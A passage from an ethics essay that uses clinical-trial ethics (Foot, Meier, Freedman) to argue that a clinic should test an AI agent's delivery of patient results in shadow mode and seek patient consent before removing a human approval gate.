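Philippa Foot argued in 1967 that our duty not to injure people is stronger than our duty to help them, which could justify some of this preference. But the clinic is more than a bystander, because it took on the job of delivering the results and decided to install the gate. The Royal Statistical Society similarly pointed out that starting with tiny doses and raising them in tiny steps could make drug trials almost risk-free but would add years to each drug's development, and it doubted that society would want this.

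The statistician Paul Meier suggested that most people would willingly give up a modest expected gain to help researchers learn something valuable. Freedman doubted that enough seriously ill patients would agree, and insisted that they be free to refuse: "We do not conscript patients to serve as subjects in clinical trials." It would be a form of conscription if the clinic exposed patients to an experimental permission without telling them.

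A duty to learn therefore doesn't automatically give the clinic a right to experiment on people. The clinic could first have the agent choose a recipient for each result without sending anything, and compare its choices with the staff's. If the agent did well, the clinic could ask patients whether they wanted faster delivery in exchange for a small, stated risk of a misdirected result. Patients who agreed would be risking their own information for their own benefit, and the clinic could start with one of them.
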